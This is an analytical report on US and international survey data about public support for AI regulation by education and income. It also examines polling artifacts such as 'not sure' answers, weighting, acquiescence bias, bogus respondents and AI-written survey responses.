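### Pausing or banning advanced AI

AIPI asked three questions, each pairing two of three policies: a ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones, mandatory guardrails for advanced AI, and no regulation of AI systems. The ban would last until further research had proved the more powerful systems safe.

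| Choice offered | Answer | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails | 83% | 74% |
| | No regulation | 7% | 9% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban | 63% | 63% |
| | No regulation | 18% | 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | Ban | 13% | 25% |
| | Guardrails | 76% | 60% |

Graduates and non-graduates both preferred guardrails to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. Non-graduates were about twice as likely as graduates to choose a ban over guardrails, a 12-point difference that chance would not easily explain. There was no education gap when the choice was between a ban and no regulation.

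Support for a ban also fell much more among graduates once guardrails were an option. While 63% of graduates preferred a ban to no regulation, only 13% preferred it to guardrails, so at least 50% chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. For non-graduates the minimum is 38%. Many people who support a ban in a poll, especially graduates, therefore seem to want strict rules of some kind. AIPI found a similar but weaker pattern when it asked about banning local data centers.

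Bullock and colleagues detected no effect of education on support for bans in 2023. This may be because they asked how far people agreed with each ban without offering a milder alternative, which made their questions similar to AIPI's choice between a ban and no regulation.

Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey also allows a comparison by income. It asked adults how much they supported several approaches to developing advanced AI, and they could support more than one. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The table ranks the three approaches with the most support in each group.

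| Group | Most support | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | Regulation like pharmaceuticals | Regulation like software | Heavily regulated development |
| Non-graduates | Heavily regulated development | Regulation like pharmaceuticals | Immediate pause |
| Household income under $50,000 | Heavily regulated development | Immediate pause | Regulation like pharmaceuticals |
| $50,000–$100,000 | Heavily regulated development | Regulation like pharmaceuticals | Regulation like software |
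| $100,000 or more | Regulation like software | Heavily regulated development | Regulation like pharmaceuticals |

An immediate pause ranked in the top three among non-graduates and people on low incomes, but not among graduates or people on higher incomes. The richest group's first choice was to regulate AI like software, which is probably the lightest of these approaches because companies can usually sell software without prior approval. This fits AIPI's results, but rankings don't show how large the gaps are, so a pause could have missed the graduates' top three by a single point.

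Non-graduates may be more willing to stop AI development because they expect less from it. Someone who thinks more powerful AI will bring better medicine has a reason to oppose a ban that someone who expects no benefit lacks. People who doubt that companies will follow guardrails or that the government will enforce them may also prefer a simple ban. Neither survey tested these explanations.

A slowdown is more popular than a stop. In a September Quinnipiac poll that offered four options for the pace of AI development, 47% of adults wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated.

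### An experiment in seven countries

Polls usually ask about one policy at a time, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the policy people like. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, separated the parts with a survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata collected the answers from its online panels in December 2025.

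On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg then estimated how support varied with each characteristic while holding the others constant, including country, age, gender and several attitudes.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Difference in support (points) |
|---|---|---|
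| Middle education | Low education | +0.500 |
| High education | Low education | +0.661 |
| Middle income | Low income | +0.392 |
| High income | Low income | +0.623 |
| Professional or manager | Not in the labor force | −0.084 (not significant) |
| Skilled non-manual worker | Not in the labor force | −0.006 (not significant) |
| Manual worker | Not in the labor force | −0.085 (not significant) |
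| Sees AI as more of a risk | Sees AI as more of an opportunity | +0.634 |

Support for regulation rose with both education and income. It differed about as much between people with high and low education as between people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity.

Most of the education effect, however, is a gap between people with very little schooling and everyone else. "Low" means not finishing upper secondary school, and "high" means having a bachelor's degree or more. Most non-graduates in rich countries are in the middle group, which differs from graduates by only 0.16 points (0.661 − 0.500), or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The low group was also small, making up 3% of the British sample (about 60 people), and Dynata gave some respondents there a weight of 16 to compensate.

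Income had a steadier effect in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, but Quinnipiac's results were nearly identical across income bands. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries whether AI needs regulation at all, while Quinnipiac asked Americans whether their government was doing enough. A person can believe strongly that AI needs regulation and still be satisfied with current policy.

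Occupation had no significant effect on support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because people in all kinds of work are concerned about job losses. Holding education and income constant may also have removed much of the difference between managers and manual workers, since the two groups differ largely in those respects. The result therefore does not show that managers and manual workers support regulation equally.

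The second part of the study was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary options with randomly varied features. Each option was a proposal for regulating AI, and it had three features:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
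| Level | National | International |

Each respondent chose between two proposals nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the features varied at random, proposals to promote safety were, on average, the same in every other way as proposals to promote innovation. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from their purpose:

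effect of safety = share of safety proposals chosen − share of innovation proposals chosen.

Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and other proposals about 44% of the time, a difference of 12.5 points. This understates how often people preferred safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. In the other pairs, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time. The difference was 2.9 points both for government authorities over technology firms and for international over national rules. Among Americans, it was 16.8 points for safety and 2.8 points for government authorities, and they had no clear preference between national and international rules.

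About four in ten respondents failed a test of whether they had read a question to the end. Excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger, so careless answers probably do not explain these results.

### Elites and everyone else

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. Both groups favored safety over innovation, but this effect was 8.5 points smaller among elites. The effect of giving authority to governments rather than companies was 8.6 points larger among elites. The two groups did not differ significantly on national or international rules.

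The result for safety may partly reflect where the elite respondents live. The comparison pools all seven countries, and 48% of Indian and 35% of Chinese respondents were in the high-income group, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China also had the weakest preference for safety, at 3.0 and 1.3 points.

The published country figures allow an estimate of how much the mix of countries affects the comparison between elites and others. If education and income were unrelated within each country, India and China would supply about 60% of the elite group but only about a fifth of the non-elite group. That difference would make the effect of safety about 6 points smaller among elites even if elites and others in each country had identical views. It would explain much less of the difference over government authority. The estimate is rough because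 it ignores occupation, but it suggests that elites' weaker preference for safety is the less reliable of the two findings. The results for general support for regulation do not have this problem, because they compare people within the same country.

Lundgren and Tallberg planned neither the elite comparison nor the analysis of general support before collecting the data. Both analyses are exploratory, so they need confirmation from another survey.

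### Wanting regulation without putting safety first

The results can show a group wanting regulation more but caring less about safety because the two parts of the study measured different things. The first measured how much people want regulation. In the second, people chose between two forms of regulation, so their choices showed only which kind they preferred.

A simple model makes the difference clear. Suppose a person values a proposal at

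*r* + *s* (if its purpose is safety) + *g* (if the government develops it),

where *r* is how much the person wants regulation of any kind. Because *r* is the same for both proposals in a pair, it has no influence on the choice. The table shows how two people would rate a pair of proposals.

| Person | *r* | *s* | *g* | Safety rules from technology firms | Innovation rules from the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
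| Senior manager | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Shop worker | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

The manager values both proposals more than the shop worker does, but the manager would choose the innovation rules and the shop worker would choose the safety rules. The manager may want regulation for reasons other than safety, such as clear rules that let a company use AI without fear of lawsuits.

The survey partly supports this account. The correlation between seeing AI as a risk and wanting regulation was only 0.11, which means many people must want regulation for other reasons. But people who saw AI as a risk tended to have a stronger preference for safety over innovation. If elites expect more benefits and fewer dangers from AI, as the richest Americans do, they could want regulation but put less weight on safety. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether this explains the elite gap.

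According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), some people support legal restrictions on AI but consider current efforts inadequate or excessive, while others reject specific regulations but trust the wider system of governance. Answers to a question about regulation in general don't show which of these views a person holds.

American evidence on the trade-off between safety and innovation is mixed. In AIPI's poll, graduates were more likely than non-graduates to choose safety review over helping companies develop AI quickly, the opposite of what the elite comparison would suggest. But AIPI's description of safety review mentioned cyberattacks and bioweapons, and most graduates do not have the high incomes of Lundgren and Tallberg's elite. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 17% of adults thought companies should develop AI that matches human experts through normal business processes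 or as quickly as possible. Of this group, 47% had a degree, a larger share than among adults overall, so some graduates seem unusually relaxed about the pace.

The evidence is more consistent on who should make the rules. Elites in the seven-country study favored government authority more than other people did, and American graduates were more likely than non-graduates to want government-led standards. In AIPI's poll, most people in both groups who gave an opinion wanted the government to set and check standards, while 26% of non-graduates and 21% of graduates preferred to let companies set and check their own.

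## How much of the education and income gaps comes from the way polls are made?

The way polls are made could account for many of the smaller gaps between graduates and non-graduates, but probably not for the largest ones. Non-graduates choose "not sure" more often, which can make them look less supportive of regulation than they are. Small subgroups, volunteer panels and differences in age and sex can also create a gap, while other features of polls probably hide one.

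### "Not sure" answers

In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 72% of graduates and 65% of non-graduates preferred a formal safety review of advanced AI to light-touch oversight. Non-graduates were no keener on light-touch oversight, which 20% of them chose, compared with 22% of graduates. The 7-point gap in support exists because 15% of non-graduates were unsure, compared with 6% of graduates. Support among people who gave an opinion is

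*F* / (*F* + *A*),

where *F* is the share in favor of a policy and *A* is the share who chose the alternative. This gives 72/94 for graduates and 65/85 for non-graduates, or about 76.5% for both.

The table repeats the calculation for other questions in the poll. The gaps are graduates minus non-graduates, calculated before rounding.

| Answer, June 2026 | Gap among all respondents | Graduates with an opinion | Non-graduates with an opinion | Gap among those with an opinion |
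|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required, not voluntary, review | +4 | 74% | 76% | −2 |
| Formal review, not light-touch oversight | +7 | 77% | 76% | 0 |
| Government-led, not company-led, standards | +10 | 76% | 69% | +7 |
| A law requiring safety tests | +14 | 90% | 81% | +8 |
| Shared standards with other countries | +15 | 77% | 62% | +15 |
| A ban, not guardrails | −12 | 15% | 29% | −15 |

The gap on required review reverses, but the new gap of 2 points is too small to mean anything. The gap on government-led standards shrinks but remains, and the gaps on international standards and a ban do not shrink. "Not sure" answers therefore explain the apparent disagreement about whether to review AI models, but not the disagreement about international standards or a ban.

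Leaving out people who are unsure amounts to assuming that they would split the same way as people with the same education who gave an opinion. If they all favored formal review, support would be 78% among graduates and 80% among non-graduates. If they all opposed it, the original 7-point gap would be correct. They might also never form a view, and a politician who wants to know how many voters actively support a policy should count them as non-supporters.

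Excluding people who are unsure can also widen a gap. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans in February 2026 how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years. Among lower-income adults, 32% said the effect would be negative, compared with 24% of upper-income adults, a gap of 8 points. But 27% of the lower-income group were unsure, compared with 11% of the upper-income group. Among people with an opinion, 44% of the lower-income group and 27% of the upper-income group were negative, a gap of 17 points.

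Many of these unsure people probably have no opinion to report. In the same survey, half of those who had heard nothing about AI were unsure how it would affect society, compared with 8% of those who had heard a lot. Leaving out the unsure therefore produces a better-informed group of non-graduates or poorer people, who may not represent the rest.

Pollsters influence how many people say they are unsure. Quinnipiac's interviewers do not read out "don't know" as an option, and in the March Quinnipiac University Poll only 3% of non-graduates and almost no graduates did not say how concerned they were about AI. *What Pew's Defense of Polling Accuracy Tells Us*, an iMediaEthics article, objects that such questions produce opinions on subjects many people have never considered, and that small changes in wording easily shift these answers. If so, Quinnipiac's poll contains some weak opinions that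 AIPI's would have recorded as "not sure", and more of them would come from non-graduates than from graduates.

### The margin on a difference

The 7-point gap on formal review is also small enough to be due to chance. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(*d* × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' percentages written as fractions, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of respondents, and *d* is the design effect. AIPI interviewed 320 graduates and 687 non-graduates. If both were simple random samples, *d* would be 1 and the margin would be 6.1 points, so a 7-point gap would just count as statistically significant.

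AIPI's own margin of error shows that *d* is larger. A simple random sample of 1,007 people has a margin of 3.09 points, but AIPI states 4.2, which implies a design effect of (4.2/3.09)², or about 1.85. If the design effect is the same for graduates and non-graduates, the margin on the difference rises to 8.3 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to +15. Even if the two groups had identical views, about one such poll in ten would show a gap of at least 7 points in either direction.

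A poll with the same design and mix of respondents would need to be much larger, about 2,900 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points.

Checking instead whether the two groups' margins of error overlap is too strict a test. The margins here are 6.7 points for graduates and 4.9 for non-graduates, so they overlap unless the gap is more than 11.6 points. A gap of 9 or 10 points would fail this test, even though chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

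Asking many questions also makes it more likely that some gaps will appear by chance. AIPI asked 25 questions about AI, so even if education made no difference to any of the answers, one or two questions would probably show a statistically significant gap. A reader who searches the tables for the most striking result is likely to find one of these chance gaps. Gaps of 14 or 15 points are much harder to explain this way.

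### What weighting can fix

Most of the extra uncertainty comes from weighting. In YouGov's August 2025 survey on AI, the weights ranged from 0.05 to 6.27, so one respondent could count for more than a hundred times as much as another. When the weights average 1, the design effect is roughly

1 + *s*²,

where *s* is their standard deviation. YouGov's was 0.891, which gives a design effect of 1.79. This raises the margin for 1,122 respondents from 2.9 to 3.9 points, the figure YouGov reports.

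Most people decline to take part in polls, and weighting cannot fully make up for their absence. Pew's February survey had a cumulative response rate of only 3%, which is the product of the rates at each stage. Of the people Pew tried to recruit to its panel, 12% responded, 74% of those agreed to join, 40% of those were still active, and 87% of the active members it invited took the survey.

A low response rate doesn't bias a poll if the people who answer hold the same views as those who don't. Weighting by education corrects the national result but not the education gap, because counting every graduate as 0.8 of a person doesn't change the percentage of graduates who favor a policy. The gap is still wrong if the non-graduates who respond hold different views from the non-graduates who refuse.

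Weighting can reduce that error only by using other characteristics. Pew weights education jointly with age, gender and race, so its sample has, for example, the right share of young people without a degree. It also weights by volunteering, internet use and voting, because people who join panels may be unusually active citizens. These adjustments help if people who take surveys have similar views to people of the same age, education and habits who don't.

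Some difference probably remains. People who have barely heard of AI and dislike filling in forms are unlikely to join an online panel, and they are more common among those with little schooling. Polls therefore probably understate how many non-graduates have no opinion. AIPI's sample leaves out still more of these people because it covers only likely voters, and 92% of its non-graduates reported voting in 2024. The effect on the gaps in concern or support is harder to predict because nobody knows what the missing people would say.

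### Agreement and unfamiliar terms

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, this tendency is stronger among people with less education, and even stronger when an interviewer is present. Pew recommends asking people to choose between two statements, and found in an experiment that this changed both the overall result and how answers differed by education.

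Agreement bias would make non-graduates look more supportive of any statement in favor of regulation, and so hide a gap in support rather than create one. This may partly explain why the education gap was only about 3 points when AIPI asked whether people agreed with three such statements. It could also have reduced the effect of education in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, which asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation.

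The link between education and the tendency to agree with survey statements is less certain than it once seemed. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) reanalyzed a 2020 experiment in which respondents saw either a claim about political news or its opposite. If people answered consistently, the share accepting a claim would equal the share rejecting its opposite, so the difference between the two measures agreement bias. The original researchers had reported more bias among less educated people, but 14 of the 2,055 respondents had an education code of −3105 on an eight-level scale. Without those 14, the bias was largest among people with postgraduate degrees.

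Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels.

| Survey | Respondents analyzed | Average agreement bias | Relationship with education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on Lucid, 2020 | 1,400 | 15 points | More bias among the more educated |
| Repeat, on the same platform | 2,193 | 12 points | More bias among the more educated |
| Repeat, on the higher-quality Bovitz panel | 3,036 | 5 points | None |

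They concluded that the strange result came from careless and dishonest respondents, some of whom had claimed degrees they did not have. The pattern was weaker but still present among people on the first platform who passed every attention check. So a poor panel can produce a false education gap even when the pollster screens for inattention. This is a reason for caution about AIPI's poll, which weighted respondents by whether they passed such checks.

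Unfamiliar terms can distort answers too. Pew advises question writers to consider respondents' education and avoid jargon. AIPI used about 150 words, including two government acronyms, to ask whether Congress should put an AI testing center on a permanent legal basis. On that question, 17% of graduates and 21% of non-graduates answered "not sure", compared with 7% and 9% on a short, one-sentence AIPI question about an "off switch". The harder question raised uncertainty by similar amounts in both groups. Difficult wording may still lead some non-graduates to guess, but these figures offer little evidence that it creates the education gap.

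### Bogus and AI-written answers

Online panels pay people for each survey, so some members finish as many as they can without reading them. Pew Research Center calls these members bogus respondents and reports that they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers seek out those groups. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

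AIPI's results by age and ethnicity fit a pattern that bogus answers might produce. Among voters under 35, 32% opposed the law requiring safety tests, compared with 4% to 13% of each older group. Among Hispanic voters, 31% opposed it, compared with 9% of white voters. Young and Hispanic voters may really hold these views, and AIPI had only 55 Hispanic respondents. But if some of the young opponents gave bogus answers, those answers probably widen the education gap, because about three-quarters of the poll's respondents under 35 said they had no degree.

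The effect depends on how bogus respondents answer and which group they claim to belong to. If they answer at random and are equally common in both groups, they make the groups look more alike. If 10% of each group answered at random, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9. If they cluster in one group, they can badly distort the percentage giving a rare answer. Suppose 16 of AIPI's 320 graduates were bogus and all chose a ban over guardrails. Support for a ban among the genuine graduates would then be about 8%, not 13%. If the same 16 had all chosen formal review, genuine support for it would be about 71%, compared with the reported 72%.

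Pollsters have no simple way to remove bogus respondents. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes three methods that Pew tested in August. One of them, matching respondents to voter records, made the results less accurate because it also removed genuine people.

AI could now supply false survey answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that gives a language model a fictional age, income, education and home state and has it complete surveys in character. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It identified 95.5% of state capitals correctly when answering as people with postgraduate degrees, but only 30% when answering as people who had not finished high school. It also made more spelling mistakes when answering as less educated people.

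Such a program could be especially misleading in a comparison by class, because it might give stereotyped answers when posing as a poor or uneducated person, and pollsters could mistake the stereotype for a real difference. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential race. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

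Researchers disagree about how often AI writes survey responses. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members over time. One author works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another has advised it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), a Prolific-funded study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-written, and about 16% of those from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that nobody outside Prolific could check the detection tool.

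Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide better evidence because they also tested their methods on 211 people they watched take the survey in person. Only 2.4% of them failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% among Mechanical Turk users. These rates may include people who looked up or pasted answers as well as AI respondents.

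The flagged responses matter especially for polls about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked whether it was ethical to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.47 among flagged responses and 1.04 among the rest. If respondents who use AI this way also favor it more generally, online polls will make the public look friendlier to AI than it is. The effect on the education gap depends on what level of education these respondents claim. Westwood thinks polls using random telephone numbers or addresses are probably immune, which would include Quinnipiac's and Pew's.

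Genuine respondents also use chatbots for help. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of the Prolific users in one study had used them in some of their survey work. This mainly affects questions that people answer in their own words, but almost all the education gaps in AI polls come from multiple-choice questions.

### What broad categories hide

Of the non-graduates in AIPI's poll, 35% had attended college without finishing a degree and 22% had a two-year associate's degree, so more than half had been to college. Another 39% had only a high-school diploma, and 4% had not finished high school.

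If opinion changes gradually with schooling, grouping everyone without a degree together understates the difference between the most and least educated. In NORC's survey, 61% of graduates trusted AI's information at least somewhat, compared with 48% of people with some college and 41% of those with high school or less. Combining the two non-graduate groups in AIPI's proportions would give an average of about 45%. That is 16 points below graduates, while people who never went to college are 20 points below.

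Household income needs more correction than most polls give it. Pew adjusts it for local prices and for the number of people it supports:

adjusted income = (income / local price level) × √(3 / household size).

A single person in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and a family of five in San Francisco might each earn $75,000 a year. Prices are 19.7% below the national average in Pine Bluff and 18.2% above it in San Francisco. After adjusting for local prices and household size, Pew would count the single person as upper income, at about $162,000, and the family as lower income, at about $49,000. Quinnipiac would put both in its $50,000 to $100,000 band.

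Such errors usually make income look less important than it is. If a poll divides people into two equal groups by income and puts 15% of each in the wrong group, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 7. The large income gaps in Quinnipiac's polls may therefore be underestimates. Age makes these gaps harder to interpret, however, because students and retired people often have low incomes but may view AI differently from working people with the same income.

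### Age, sex and race

Graduates and non-graduates can also differ for reasons unrelated to education. In AIPI's poll, 56% of graduates but only 43% of non-graduates were men. Even if a degree made no difference to anyone's opinion, this would produce an education gap of

(0.56 − 0.43) × (men's percentage − women's percentage).

When AIPI asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, 23% of men and 44% of women were "mostly concerned". The larger share of men among graduates would therefore make graduates 2.7 points less likely than non-graduates to be mostly concerned. The actual gap was 6 points (30% of graduates and 36% of non-graduates), so sex could explain almost half of it.

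That imbalance is probably an accident of the sample, because women make up slightly more than half of American graduates. Pew weights by gender and education together, but AIPI apparently weighted by each separately. A poll weighted separately can have the right proportions of men and graduates but still have too many men among the graduates.

Age matters more for the law requiring safety tests, which 46% of voters under 35 supported, compared with 83% of those aged 65 or over. Graduates made up about 26% of the youngest group and 40% of the oldest. Age differences between the education groups would alone produce about 3 points of the 14-point education gap. Differences in race would produce about 1 more, although the two effects overlap because younger voters are more racially diverse. Most of the gap remains after accounting for age and race.

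Regression adjusts for several characteristics at once. A simple version is

answer = *a* + *b* × degree + *c* × age + *e* × sex + …,

where *b* estimates the gap between graduates and non-graduates of the same age and sex. Researchers need each person's answers for this, not just the crosstabs.

Regression cannot adjust for things the poll did not measure, such as a lifelong interest in technology. It also cannot correct bogus answers or show how people who refused would have answered.

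Controlling for other factors can also remove too much of a gap. Suppose a degree by itself makes people 4 points more likely to be optimistic about AI. Suppose it also raises their chance of having a high income from 20% to 60%, and a high income adds 15 points of optimism. The full gap is 10 points (4 + 0.4 × 15), but a regression that holds income constant would show only 4. Both figures are correct, since 10 points is the gap between graduates and non-graduates overall, while 4 points is the gap between those who earn the same. Controlling for party creates a similar problem if education influences how people vote.

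A regression that adjusts for income may find no effect of education even where graduates and non-graduates disagree. Bullock and colleagues detected no effect of education on support for slowing or banning AI after adjusting for income, so their result does not rule out an overall gap. If the sample is sound, the unadjusted percentages are the right ones for a campaign that wants to know what voters without a degree think.

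### A checklist for reading a crosstab

- Compare the "not sure" answers, then recalculate the gap without them. Be wary of a gap that appears in only one version.
- Find the size of the smaller group. With about 300 graduates and 700 non-graduates, a gap of less than 8 or 9 points may well be chance.
- Check whether the pollster chose respondents at random or drew on volunteers. Doubt surprising results about rare opinions or small groups in volunteer panels.
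- Read the whole question. Agreement with a single statement is weaker evidence than a choice between two.
- See who is in each category, especially "no degree" and the lowest income band.
- Look at the columns for age and sex. If they differ sharply on the question, they may account for part of the education gap.
- Look for the same gap in a poll that used a different method and wording.

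## Do knowledge and use of AI explain the education gap?

Graduates say they know more about AI than other adults do, and they use it much more. Differences in knowledge explain less than half of the education gaps in opinion. Use is more closely related to opinion, but this is partly because people who like AI choose to use it. In experiments, a first session with AI changes attitudes only modestly.

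### Who knows about AI and who uses it

The table gives answers by degree from the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll.

| Answer, March 2026 | Four-year degree | No four-year degree | Education gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a great deal or a good amount about AI | 55% | 39% | +16 |
| Knows hardly anything about AI | 9% | 25% | −16 |
| Has never used AI tools | 16% | 33% | −17 |
| Uses AI to help do their job (employed adults) | 50% | 22% | +28 |
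| Has used AI to write something | 41% | 21% | +20 |
| Has used AI to analyze data | 38% | 21% | +17 |
| Has used AI to research a topic | 60% | 46% | +14 |
| Has used AI for medical advice | 24% | 18% | +6 |
| Has used AI for companionship | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The education gap in AI use is wider at work than for private purposes, partly because graduates hold more of the white-collar jobs, where AI is most useful. If workers in the same type of job used AI equally often whatever their education, the gap at work would be about 13 points, not 28. The rest could come from differences between jobs within these broad categories, since receptionists and lawyers both count as white-collar workers.

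Use and knowledge of AI also rise with income. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of people with household incomes under $50,000 had never used AI, compared with 7% of those above $200,000. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income adults used chatbots, compared with 66% of upper-income adults, and that 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults.

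The education gap in use does not seem to be closing. NORC asked about it three times in 2025.

| At least occasional use of AI | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal use: high school or less | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Personal use: bachelor's degree or more | 59% | 68% | 78% |
| Gap (points) | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| Use at work: high school or less | 27% | 43% | 38% |
| Use at work: bachelor's degree or more | 58% | 63% | 74% |
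| Gap (points) | 31 | 20 | 36 |

Both gaps narrowed over the summer and then widened. Each survey had only 1,100 to 1,250 respondents, so the net increase since April could be due to chance. If graduates' use approaches 100%, the gap in whether people use AI at all must eventually shrink, but a gap in how often or how well people use it could remain.

Many people who don't use AI have little interest in starting. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten adults who did not use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third cited not knowing how. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

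### Does familiarity reassure people or alarm them?

Using AI could make people calmer about it if they find that it is useful and fairly ordinary, and that they can live with its mistakes. But it could also worry them, since they may watch it do an hour of their work in a minute and start to wonder what else it could do. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, takes the second view when it comes to jobs, arguing that familiarity makes the risk feel more personal.

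*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of research on public attitudes, reports that people who have experience with a particular use of AI generally view that use more positively. It also cites evidence that people who know the tasks AI would automate may be less supportive, and describes the findings on computer and AI literacy as mixed.

Quinnipiac's results by self-rated knowledge give some support to both predictions.

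| Answer, March 2026 | Knows a great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
| Can hardly ever trust AI's information | 25% | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 54% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |

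People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned about it, but they were also much more excited about it than people who said they knew hardly anything. Those who knew hardly anything were the least likely to be very concerned and by far the most likely to distrust AI's answers.

Only about 200 respondents claimed to know a great deal, but the 19-point difference in strong concern between the top and bottom groups is too large to be explained by chance. Knowledge may not cause the difference, though, since people who are frightened of AI or thrilled by it have a reason to read about it.

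Gottfried and colleagues' results suggest that as people hear more about AI, they mostly move from uncertainty to optimism. Among adults who had heard a lot about AI, 29% expected it to affect them positively over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. The share expecting a negative effect was 31% in both groups, while the share answering "not sure" was 12% among those who had heard a lot and 24% among those who had heard a little.

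Differences by age complicate the idea that familiarity with AI reassures people. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over, yet the younger group is more likely to expect AI to be bad for society (48% versus 35%). Young people may have other reasons for pessimism, such as having a whole career ahead of them, but using chatbots has not been enough to make them enthusiastic.

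### How much of the gap does knowledge account for?

Quinnipiac did not publish answers by knowledge and education together, but its separate tables allow an estimate. The method is to assume that knowledge is all that matters, and to calculate how large the education gap would then be:

expected share = sum over knowledge levels of (share of the group at that level × share of all adults at that level who give the answer).

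For the belief that AI's information can hardly ever be trusted, the four levels of knowledge give

graduates: (16 × 25 + 39 × 20 + 35 × 25 + 9 × 44) / 99 = 24.8%

non-graduates: (12 × 25 + 27 × 20 + 34 × 25 + 25 × 44) / 98 = 28.5%.

The divisors are not exactly 100 because of rounding and because a few people did not rate their knowledge. The expected gap is 3.7 points, while the actual gap is 13. Differences in knowledge thus account for a little over a quarter of it. The same calculation for other questions gives these results:

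| Answer, March 2026 | Actual education gap (points) | Gap expected from knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Can hardly ever trust AI's information | −13 | −3.7 |
| More harm than good in daily life | −7 | −1.3 |
| More harm than good in health care | −8 | −0.6 |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | +12 | +5.2 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | +9 | +2.0 |
| AI's developers do not represent my interests | +11 | +4.5 |

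If graduates and non-graduates had the same mix of knowledge about AI, the gaps between them in excitement and in views of developers would shrink by around two-fifths, but the gap on health care would shrink very little.

The calculation uses answers from all adults at each level of knowledge, and most adults who know hardly anything about AI are non-graduates. Some of their distrust may come from other things that go with having less education, so the calculation slightly overstates how much of the gap knowledge explains. If the education gap is the same size at every level of knowledge, correcting for this reduces the 3.7 points to about 3.3.

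A more serious problem is that the knowledge groups differ in age. Half of the Silent Generation (born from 1928 to 1945) said they knew hardly anything about AI, compared with 10% of Generation Z, so an apparent effect of knowledge may partly be an effect of age. The role of knowledge could also be understated, because four self-rated levels are a crude measure and a better one might account for more of the gap.

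Use of AI seems to explain much more of the education gap than knowledge does, at least for trust. In NORC's November survey, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, as did 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. The average among all users was about 68%. Since 78% of graduates and 50% of people with a high-school education or less used AI, the difference in use alone would put trust at about 58% among graduates (0.78 × 68 + 0.22 × 20) and 44% in the less educated group, a gap of 14 points compared with the actual 20.

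But this calculation treats all of the difference between users and non-users as an effect of use, when distrust of AI may also keep people from using it. The calculation also fails on NORC's question about whether AI would make society worse. Frequent users were much less likely to think it would, so graduates should have been about 5 points less pessimistic than people with a high-school education or less, but the two groups were within 2 points of each other. Something else about graduates must make them more pessimistic than their use of AI would suggest.

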